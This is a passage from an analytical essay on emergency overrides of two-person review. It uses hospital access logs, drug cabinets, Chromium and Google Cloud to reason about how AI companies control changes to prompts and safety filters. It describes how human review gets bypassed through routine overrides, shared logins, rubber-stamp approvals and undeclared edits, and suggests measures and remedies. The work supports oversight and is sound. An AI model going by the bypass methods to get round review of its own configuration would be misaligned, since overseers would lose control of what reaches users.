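The 17% and 0.07% reported for those hospitals can't be shares of the same total. If the 54,096 uses of the general exception were 17% of record views, there were about 318,000 views, and the 67 emergency uses would be 0.02% of them. If the 67 uses were 0.07%, there were only about 96,000 views, and the general exception would account for 57%. The gap is too large to be a rounding error. Hystad describes the 17% as a share of record views in one place and of records opened in another, so it's also unclear what that figure measures.

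The two counts don't depend on the denominator, and they show that staff used the general exception about 800 times as often as the emergency path. The 17% is similar to the figure from Rikshospitalet, but that hospital counted documents read or written, and a doctor may open several documents in one record, so the similarity is weaker support for the 17% than it seems.

The Rikshospitalet project also found that a third of those who used the exception most often did not deliberately choose a reason from the list. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half found the exception irritating and the other half said people got used to it. If many of the recorded reasons are just the nearest option on the screen, the hospital can count exceptions accurately without knowing why people used them.

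### Two months at Sørlandet Hospital

Hystad's figures are the most detailed. Sørlandet Hospital introduced new access rules in October 2012, when its record system had 6,576 users. The rules based access on decisions about a patient's care, such as a referral or a planned appointment, rather than only on the employee's department. In August and September 2013, staff still used an exception 33,577 times, or about 550 times a day.

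| Reason recorded | Uses | Share of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Request from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Request from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Patient notified to the hospital | 1,410 | 4.2% |
| Outside test result or note to assess | 1,315 | 3.9% |
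| Emergency path ("blue light") | 180 | 0.5% |
| Other reasons, including research and requests from relatives | 1,598 | 4.8% |

Most of these reasons describe regular office work. Staff used the emergency path about three times a day, and the thesis doesn't establish how many of those cases were real emergencies. The table shows shares of all exceptions, so without the total number of record views, nobody can calculate an emergency share comparable with the 15% and 17% reported elsewhere.

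The counts by job also point to office work. They are averages over the whole two months for some of the jobs that used exceptions most.

| Job | People | Average uses per person |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers (*fagarbeidere*) | 19 | 47.1 |
| Administrative officers (*konsulenter*) | 115 | 43.0 |
| Audiologists | 16 | 27.4 |
| Secretaries | 588 | 19.9 |
| Unit managers | 131 | 11.4 |
| Senior doctors | 452 | 7.6 |
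| Doctors in specialist training | 278 | 7.0 |

On average, a full-time administrative officer used an exception about once every working day, and a senior doctor about once every six working days. Secretaries averaged fewer uses than administrative officers, but there were so many secretaries that they accounted for roughly 11,700 uses, or 35% of the total. The two groups of doctors together accounted for about 16%.

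The hospital's 2,401 nurses, its largest group, are not among the twelve jobs with the heaviest use. Even if nurses had made all the exceptions outside those twelve jobs, they would have averaged only 3.4 each. The hospital-wide average of about five per person does not show these differences. An AI company should likewise break its share down by team, since one team may use the override every day while the others never use it.

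At five minutes each, checking all 33,577 exceptions would have taken about 2,800 hours, or more than eight people working full time for the two months. Checking the 180 emergency uses would have taken 15 hours. Hystad also cites interviews in which hospitals said they had too many exceptions to follow up systematically.

In the two hospital datasets that covered both paths, staff used the easier path hundreds of times as often as the other. An AI company that offers a quick exception alongside a formal emergency procedure should therefore count both. If it counted only the formal procedure, it could truthfully report a tiny share of emergency use even while engineers used the quick exception to skip review every day.

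The percentages apply much less well to AI companies. These hospitals had thousands of employees who needed information about patients moving between departments. An AI company may have a few dozen people who can edit prompts and filters, and it can predict most of their work. Hospital staff were also mostly opening records. An unnecessary lookup invades one patient's privacy, while a bad prompt can affect every user.

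The same share of emergency changes also creates more review work at a company that makes more changes. In the earlier invented example, ten reviews a month were enough to deter misuse of up to 50 emergency events. At a share of 15%, similar to the hospital figures, a company with 200 changes a month would have 30 emergency events, so ten reviews would be enough. A company with 2,000 changes would have 300, too many for ten reviews to deter misuse. The smaller company might still want to find out why about one in seven of its changes can't wait for a colleague's approval.

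### Needs and misuse outside the count

A count of exceptions leaves out people who needed access and didn't get it. Hystad cites a survey, published by Andresen and Aasland in 2008, in which 26.5% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers said that a lack of access had kept them from doing parts of their job. A company with a low share of emergency access should check whether its engineers are leaving faults in place because the override is too hard to use.

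The count also excludes misuse of ordinary access. In the same survey, 17.6% admitted reading patient records without a professional reason at least once. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 13.6% admitted the same, and 51.9% agreed at least slightly that they could open information about patients they weren't responsible for. Staff with such wide access can snoop without using an exception. These figures are self-reported and may understate misconduct.

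An engineer who can edit a live prompt directly has no reason to use an emergency flag, so her edits never appear in the flag's log. A company with a lot of standing access could report that none of its changes used the emergency path, even if it had almost no control over its configuration.

The emergency share doesn't measure misuse among the exceptions either. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* (Stark, Gewald and colleagues, 2018) sorted more than 60,000 accesses to data at a large university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones, and checked the results by hand and with a group of outside experts. The method lets the hospital's data protection officer concentrate on the questionable cases instead of a random sample, much as the scoring pilot in Oslo did. But a questionable access isn't proof of misuse, and a hospital could have many exceptions with few questionable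 ones, or few exceptions with many questionable ones among them.

If a high share of access to AI configuration goes through the emergency path, a company should look for the reasons before it accuses anyone. Most of the reasons recorded at Sørlandet describe legitimate work. Røstad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in their log to start working out how staff could meet the same needs without an exception.

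### Drug cabinets and code changes

Hospital drug cabinets are closer in form to an override of change review than patient record lookups are, because opening a record doesn't normally require a second person's approval. Many wards keep medicines in locked electronic cabinets, and a nurse normally takes a drug out after a pharmacist has checked the doctor's order. An override lets the nurse take it before that check, and the cabinet logs the withdrawal.

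The natural measure is overrides as a share of all withdrawals, but this includes overrides that were unavoidable. Suppose nurses make 1,000 withdrawals and 60 are overrides, 50 of them for drugs that patients needed within minutes. The override rate is 6%, but avoidable overrides are at most 1% of withdrawals. A hospital can also lower its rate by allowing overrides for fewer drugs, even if nurses' judgement stays the same. An AI company that compares its rate with another's would therefore have to check which settings each one lets engineers change without review.

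The possible harm also differs. A pharmacist's check protects one patient from one wrong dose, and the need for speed is often obvious at the bedside, whereas a prompt edit can affect millions of conversations. Even a reliable override rate for drug cabinets would therefore be a poor target for an AI company.

Software projects have also allowed review after the fact. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, once let developers label a change "TBR", for "to be reviewed". The change entered the shared code immediately, and a reviewer was supposed to read it later. The project has since withdrawn the label and requires review before a change enters the code. Software can still approve a few kinds of change without a human reviewer, such as an exact reversal of an earlier change.

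Chromium's replacement suggests that a project can keep a fast route for simple reversals without letting developers postpone review of new code. The same division would suit AI configuration. An engineer could restore a previously approved prompt without a colleague's approval, but would need it for new wording. AI companies have more reason than Chromium to insist on prior review, because a prompt can take effect at once, while code that enters Chromium goes through further testing before it reaches most Chrome users.

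More recently, Amplifying found that 44.3% of the agent-written GitHub changes it sampled had no human reviewer. If the sample was random, the true proportion was probably between 38% and 51%.

That figure shows that review by a second person is far from universal in software, even for code written by AI, but it doesn't measure how often developers use emergency paths. Many GitHub projects don't require a second person to review changes, so their developers had no rule to bypass, and nothing suggests that most of the changes were urgent. A company that wants two-person control over its prompts can't assume that engineers already work that way and has to enforce it in the deployment tool.

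### Google's "exceedingly rare" grants

Google Cloud calls temporary grants for its most sensitive production roles "exceedingly rare", and staff audit each one. The contrast with the hospitals' thousands of exceptions a month suggests that an organisation can keep privileged access rare, but Google Cloud gives neither a count nor a share.

The audits don't much narrow the estimate of how often emergency paths are used. If each audit took half a day, a team of five could complete about 200 a month. Two hundred grants a month might be very few for a company of Google's size, but for a start-up with ten engineers it would be almost one per engineer every working day.

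The claim also covers only one of several emergency routes. Google Cloud says safe proxies largely eliminate the need for grants, so much of the urgent work has presumably moved to the proxies. Some engineers can also use approved shell sessions or, on less tightly controlled services, the emergency flag. Grants could therefore be very rare even if engineers often used one of the other routes.

Google's grants also require another person's approval, so they don't bypass two-person control. The closest equivalents to the 3 a.m. engineer acting alone are the emergency flag and the shell sessions that Google allows without approval during a lockout. Google Cloud's account of production access includes no figures for either.

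The account dates from June 2024 and is meant to reassure customers, so it warrants some caution. Still, the claim is plausible, because Google has spent years replacing direct access with automation and narrower tools. It is strongest as evidence about systems that people rarely need to operate by hand, such as those that manage identities.

AI companies probably revise prompts and filter settings much more often, and a new model or a new form of abuse can require a quick change. Emergency changes may still be a small share of the total if most edits can wait for a colleague's approval. To test that, a company would need to publish how many changes required approval, how many went live without it, and how many of those its engineers had declared as emergencies.

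## Why emergency paths become routine and how to reverse it

Norwegian hospital staff used most of their exceptions for ordinary work. The same could happen at an AI company even if all its engineers are honest, because using the emergency path may take less time than waiting for a colleague.

### The engineer's choice

Let *Dₙ* be the minutes an engineer would wait for normal approval, and *Dₑ* the minutes the emergency path takes, including the time to write a reason. As before, *q* is the chance that somebody reviews the change afterwards. *B* is the time a review costs her, mostly in finding records and answering questions. If she considers only her own time, she takes the emergency path when

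**Dₑ + q·B < Dₙ**

Suppose the override takes an engineer two minutes and a review takes her another hour. If the company reviews every emergency change, using the override takes her 62 minutes in total, so she would rather wait 40 minutes for a colleague. If it reviews one in four, the override takes her 17 minutes on average, so she uses it.

Her comparison leaves out the risk of a bad change. In the earlier invented example, skipping review added $60,000 of expected harm, but that harm falls on the company and its users. This formula describes an honest engineer saving time, unlike the deterrence formula, which dealt with deliberate misuse.

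Use of the emergency path can keep growing, because more emergencies leave reviewers less time for each one. Suppose that each month a company makes 400 changes that need approval, and its reviewers can handle ten emergency changes. At first, only eight changes would wait more than 62 minutes for approval, so those eight go through the emergency path. The company reviews them all, and the number stays at eight. Then an approver leaves, waits get longer, and 20 changes would wait more than 62 minutes.

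| Month | Emergency changes | Chance of review | Expected cost of the emergency path | Changes that would wait longer than that for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 32 minutes | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 25% | 17 minutes | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 10% | 8 minutes | 200 |
| 4 | 200 | 5% | 5 minutes | 240 |

If engineers judge the chance of review by the previous month, the last figure in each row becomes the next month's number of emergencies, and the emergency share rises from 5% to 50% in three months.

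Replacing the approver may not reverse this. Suppose that even with the original staff, about 140 changes a month waited more than six and a half minutes for normal approval. If all 140 go through as emergencies, each has only a 7% chance of review, so the override takes about six minutes on average and is still quicker than normal approval. The company would have to review many more overrides for a while, or make normal approval much faster.

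Unlike the engineers in the model, many real engineers follow a rule because they think it is right, and they can do other work while they wait. No AI company has published data that would test the model. But Barrett and colleagues warn of the same outcome, based on their experience at Google. They say that without a culture that supports auditing, audits can become rubber stamps and break-glass use can become routine.

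### Permissions that don't fit the work

Engineers will use an emergency path routinely if the normal rules leave out part of their job. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence, from the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires, a large teaching hospital in Argentina. In July 2013 the hospital introduced rules about who could open a patient's record without explanation. Anyone else had to pick a reason from a list in a pop-up window, or choose "other justification" and type one.

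Over the next year, staff had to give a reason for 15% of 20.5 million accesses. They chose "other justification" about 1.06 million times, and the researchers analysed what they had typed. Nutrition staff accounted for 19% of these entries, referrals for 12% and billing for another 12%. All of this was predictable work that the rules didn't cover, even though the hospital had first studied which kinds of access its professionals considered legitimate.

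People may judge a rule differently once they are doing the work, so asking them in advance has limits. *Access Control Hygiene and the Empathy Gap in Medical IT* (2012) compared how users of medical records thought about access when setting policy in the abstract and when using the system in treatment scenarios. The mismatches suggested where hospitals might need new policy tools.

Hystad found that the problem persisted in Norway in 2014. He put several rounds of questions to a panel of users and a panel of system administrators, and concluded that access rules still fitted treatment so poorly that staff needed exceptions to keep patients safe.

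Some staff bypass the rules without using an official exception, so an emergency log would not record what they did. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* summarises a study of two small Swedish county hospitals, where caregivers stuck notes with passwords above their computers and someone had written a password on a consultation room wall. Staff also left the patient registration system logged in for everyone to use.

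Hospitals may be an extreme case. Threatpost describes researchers who shadowed clinicians and interviewed hundreds of medical workers, along with IT administrators and security experts. Their premise was that clinicians are among the worst offenders for getting around computer access rules. Engineers at an AI company don't have patients waiting and have more power to change their own tools, so they may bypass access rules less often. But their permissions can easily fail to match their work too. An engineer might own a new product's system prompt but lack permission to edit the routing rule that sends users to the right model. If the normal access path doesn't cover that rule, she may need the override at every launch.

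### Approvers who are asleep or busy

A slow approver increases *Dₙ* directly. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a physician describes how a busy colleague might come to share his login. Someone phones to ask whether a patient may have a certain medicine, and the colleague replies, "Just fix it, I'm busy." Five members of the hospital's support team knew that login sharing happened, but the study includes no observed cases and most interviewees denied doing it, so it shows why people might share a login but not how often they do.

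A shared login is worse for two-person control than an emergency override. If a lead engineer lets a colleague use her account to approve his own change, the record shows that two people looked at it when only one did. The company's share of changes made through emergency overrides stays low, and no reviewer has a reason to investigate.

Approval can also become a formality after the change has been made. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, cites a hospital where doctors wrote orders on paper, had nurses enter them in the computer, and signed the entries later. An AI team might similarly agree that its lead will approve all the night's prompt edits in the morning. That may be reasonable for urgent repairs, but the team should record the edits as emergency changes because nobody else checked them before they reached users.

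### Reasons picked from a menu

If an engineer can justify an override in two clicks, giving a reason adds almost nothing to *Dₑ*. In Buenos Aires, staff chose "other justification" much less often in the second half of the year than in the first. Alassia and colleagues suspect that many staff who had typed a reason learned to choose "patient under my care" instead, which took only two clicks. They compare this to alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings that appear too often.

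The evidence for this is suggestive. New trainee doctors start at the hospital each June or July, which could also explain why staff typed more reasons in the first half. Nobody checked whether staff who chose "patient under my care" were treating the patient.

Free text wasn't much better, since about 52% of the written justifications were nonsense or acronyms the researchers couldn't interpret. But the readable ones revealed the missing rules for nutrition, referrals and billing, which a menu couldn't have done because it didn't include those options.

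An AI company can get useful answers with less typing if the emergency-access tool fills in the incident number, the setting and the time, and checks them against other systems. The engineer then only has to explain why the normal path didn't work. "No approver answered", "the tool lacks this command" and "the approval system was down" need different fixes. A menu is enough to record these reasons if it includes a free-text option that someone reads each month.

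### No response to repeated use

People may repeat a shortcut because nobody reacted to it. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large American academic medical center. In the first seven months of 2018, the center's monitoring system caught 444 employees opening patient records without authorisation. The center emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had identified the access and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 employees received no warning.

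| | Emailed a warning | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

The center disciplined no one until the trial was over, so the email alone made the difference, although some recipients probably feared punishment. The effect is too large to be due to chance. It is less certain to apply to emergency overrides, because these employees were snooping and knew, or should have known, that they had no good reason to look. Nearly all the repeat violations involved the same patient as before. One of the three authors also worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

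Jiang and colleagues nevertheless show that a response can take very little effort. An AI company could message the engineer after every override to ask what would have let her use the normal path. Unlike a full review, the message takes none of a reviewer's time, so the company can keep sending it as the number of emergencies grows. The message shouldn't sound like an accusation. Engineers may also start to ignore these messages if they receive several a week.

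A team running a service could also use its weekly meeting to audit the past week's break-glass events, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. Peers may notice that a coworker keeps opening an unusual resource that he probably doesn't need, and having to explain the same shortcut every week may discourage people from taking it. With 12 emergencies a month, spending ten minutes on each would add about half an hour to the weekly meeting. But a team in which everyone uses the override is unlikely to object to it, so somebody from another team should attend occasionally.

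### Gradual acceptance of rule-breaking

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until people no longer treated it as a reason to stop. People can get used to departing from a rule, and stop noticing that they are doing so, without ever weighing the minutes it saves.

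A run of harmless overrides is weak evidence that overriding is safe. Suppose an unreviewed change has a 5% chance of being bad and a reviewed one has a 2% chance. A team that makes ten unreviewed changes has a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones, compared with 82% for ten reviewed changes. A team that sees none will often conclude that review was unnecessary, although skipping it more than doubled the risk of each change being bad. For a rarer disaster, such as a filter change that helps someone build a weapon, the team could go years without any warning.

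The hospital studies suggest that a rule can be at different stages of this process. Everyone who walked into the Swedish consultation room could see the password on the wall, so staff had probably stopped thinking of it as a violation. At the hospital where a doctor might say he was too busy, people still thought sharing logins was wrong, and one member of the support team called it "very regretful". In Norway, exceptions became normal for much of the workforce. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in which about 45% of users had opened records by authorising themselves.

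Management's attention can fade as well. Barrett and colleagues found that giving employees a separate, more secure workstation for live systems was expensive and hard to sustain, partly because people had less incentive to maintain the equipment once managers had moved on to other concerns. An emergency review process could decline in the same way a year after the incident that prompted it.

### Remedies and their costs

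The remedy should depend on why people use the emergency path. If they use it because the approver is asleep, a stricter warning on the override screen will not help.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid second approver on call | Slow or sleeping approvers | Standby pay and disturbed nights | A tired approver agrees to everything |
| Runbooks approved in advance | Known emergencies that can't wait for approval | Writing, testing and updating them | An engineer applies one to a fault it doesn't fit |
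| Adding recurrent needs to the normal path | Permissions that don't fit the work | Engineering time | The company widens access until almost nothing needs approval |
| Automatic expiry and reversion | Gradual acceptance of temporary workarounds | Building and testing a safe way to revert | The original fault returns, or engineers keep renewing the override |
| A monthly limit that triggers repair work | No response to repeated use | Delayed product work | Engineers stop declaring overrides or leave faults running |

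Suppose standby pay for a second approver is $1,000 a week, or $52,000 a year. In the example where skipping review adds $60,000 of expected harm, preventing one unnecessary override a year would cover the cost. If a typical override adds only $600 of expected harm, the approver would have to prevent 87 a year. A small company that mostly makes narrow, reversible changes at night may reasonably decide not to pay for a second approver.

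The company also needs to know whether approvers are checking what they approve. Barrett and colleagues suggest independently auditing all approvals of a certain kind, or a percentage of them, and letting approvers who felt pressured refer the case to a security team afterwards. Without such checks, a company could report a low emergency share after merely replacing 100 declared overrides with 100 meaningless approvals.

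A runbook is a set of written steps for dealing with a known problem. If two people approve the steps during the day, the on-call engineer can follow them alone at night, though only that engineer then decides whether the situation calls for them. Google Cloud describes teams that used to open a shell on production machines to run a few set commands from a playbook. Google gave them tools that do only those jobs, which also makes their work easier to audit.

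Runbooks go out of date or are used in cases nobody has tested, as happened with Cloudflare's killswitch procedure in December 2025. A runbook for restoring an older safety filter should therefore list which versions it covers and which protections each one lacks. The restore tool should reject any version not on the list, and the company should retest the runbook whenever the filter changes.

Adding recurring needs to the normal access path is the most lasting remedy because it removes the reason for the override. The Buenos Aires hospital added the needs it found in the typed reasons to its access rules for the next phase. It also planned to tighten access for everyone else and keep a "blue light button" for emergencies, with an audit starting with an email. Combining the added rules with tighter access elsewhere prevents a hospital from reducing exceptions simply by letting everyone in.

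Before removing an old access path, a company should find out what people use it for. Google first built a central system to log and control shell access, and later removed that access for most staff. Shell access had persisted partly because people needed it for debugging and unforeseen disasters, and partly because it was a good way to learn how the systems worked. Teams that couldn't predict which commands they would need got a proxy that checks each one.

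The normal path also needs a place to experiment. Barrett and colleagues warn that if a company provides no adequate place to test, people will test in production and circumvent its controls. An engineer who can't try a prompt on a realistic copy of the service has a reason to label the change urgent and try it on real users.

Automatic expiry stops a temporary setting from becoming permanent unnoticed, but it doesn't reduce the number of emergencies. If an override expires every four hours and the underlying fault lasts a three-day weekend, the engineer needs 18 overrides to maintain one workaround. Renewals could soon feel as routine as the original override, so the tool should link them to a single cause.

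A monthly limit should trigger repair work rather than block emergency access. In the earlier model, problems start when emergencies exceed the ten that reviewers can handle, so a limit of eight would give some warning. On the ninth emergency, the team would postpone some product work to fix the most common cause. A company that averages five unrelated emergencies a month will still have nine or more in about 7% of months by chance. If the team finds no common cause, it should be free to record that and carry on.

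### When people hold back

A company can reduce the share of changes made through emergency access by making normal approval faster or by making the override more unpleasant to use. The second approach may also discourage people from using the override in real emergencies.

In the Norwegian survey mentioned earlier, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of logging had stopped them from reading information they should have read. An emergency override that also alerts the security team and leads to an interview could deter more people.

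The engineer can also choose to do nothing. If she finds a fault at 3 a.m. and expects to face an hour of questions for fixing it, leaving it until morning has no consequences for her, but it harms users. At the hypothetical $5,000 a minute, half an hour of hesitation costs $150,000.

Hystad's panels proposed both making exceptions easier to use and fitting access rules better to the work. A company can do both by reducing the number of situations that need an exception and keeping the remaining exceptions quick to use. If the tool gathers the logs and snapshots, the engineer's part in reviewing a justified override could take ten minutes. Reviewers can reserve the hour-long questioning for changes that look unnecessary or went beyond the emergency.

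The override log doesn't show when engineers should have used the override but didn't, so a company has to find those cases another way. After each incident, reviewers can ask whether anyone considered the override and decided against it. In drills, they can watch whether a new engineer uses it when the exercise requires it. If she hesitates because she expects blame, the company can address that fear before a real outage.

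### Four measures to watch

A company can track these problems with four measures. The emergency share, defined earlier, shows how much work bypasses normal approval. The share with a repeated cause is the fraction of all emergencies whose cause led to another emergency that month. A high figure means one repair could prevent many overrides.

The cause to record is why the normal path failed, which may differ from the technical fault. For example, if staff used overrides to fix a broken filter, a bad routing rule and a misleading prompt because no approver answered, all three overrides have the same cause.

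The median wait for normal approval by a second person can be misleadingly low if it includes only finished changes, because engineers may move the changes with the longest waits to the emergency path. A company should count each of these as a wait of at least the time the engineer waited before switching. It should also report nights separately, since a few hundred quick daytime approvals can hide very slow ones at night.

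The age of an unreviewed event is the time since an emergency change whose review is not yet complete. The oldest case matters as much as the average, particularly if it loosened a safeguard. If this age rises while the number of emergencies stays constant, reviewers are falling behind, and engineers may soon notice the delay.

Take an invented month in which 12 of 400 changes were emergencies and nine of them had one cause.

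| Measure | This month | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency share | 12 of 400, or 3% | Low overall, but more than the ten events that reviewers can handle |
| Share with a repeated cause | 9 of 12, or 75% | One repair could remove most emergencies |
| Median wait for approval | 12 minutes by day, 3 hours at night | Night approval is the likely problem |
| Oldest unreviewed event | 26 days | At least one change has gone almost a month without a full review |

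If the nine overrides happened on nine different nights because neither approver answered, the company should consider paying one to be on call, even though the 3% alone might reasonably seem too low to need action. At $1,000 a week, that would cost about $480 for each override it replaced, less than even the $600 of risk from a narrow change.

The right remedy depends on why the nine overrides happened, so the reviewers need to look at the dates and settings before choosing one. If one engineer made all nine in a single night while trying to set the same threshold, the company had four emergencies, and a tool for testing thresholds on recent messages would help more than a second approver. If all nine restored an older filter, a runbook approved in advance would probably be enough.

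Whatever the cause, somebody should open the 26-day-old case at once and check what is still running. If the repair works and the other three emergencies recur at the same rate, the share should drop to about 0.75%, and reviewers could examine every event. The company should also check that undeclared changes haven't risen and that faults don't last longer than before. If either has happened, part of the drop in overrides probably comes from engineers hiding changes or leaving emergencies until morning.
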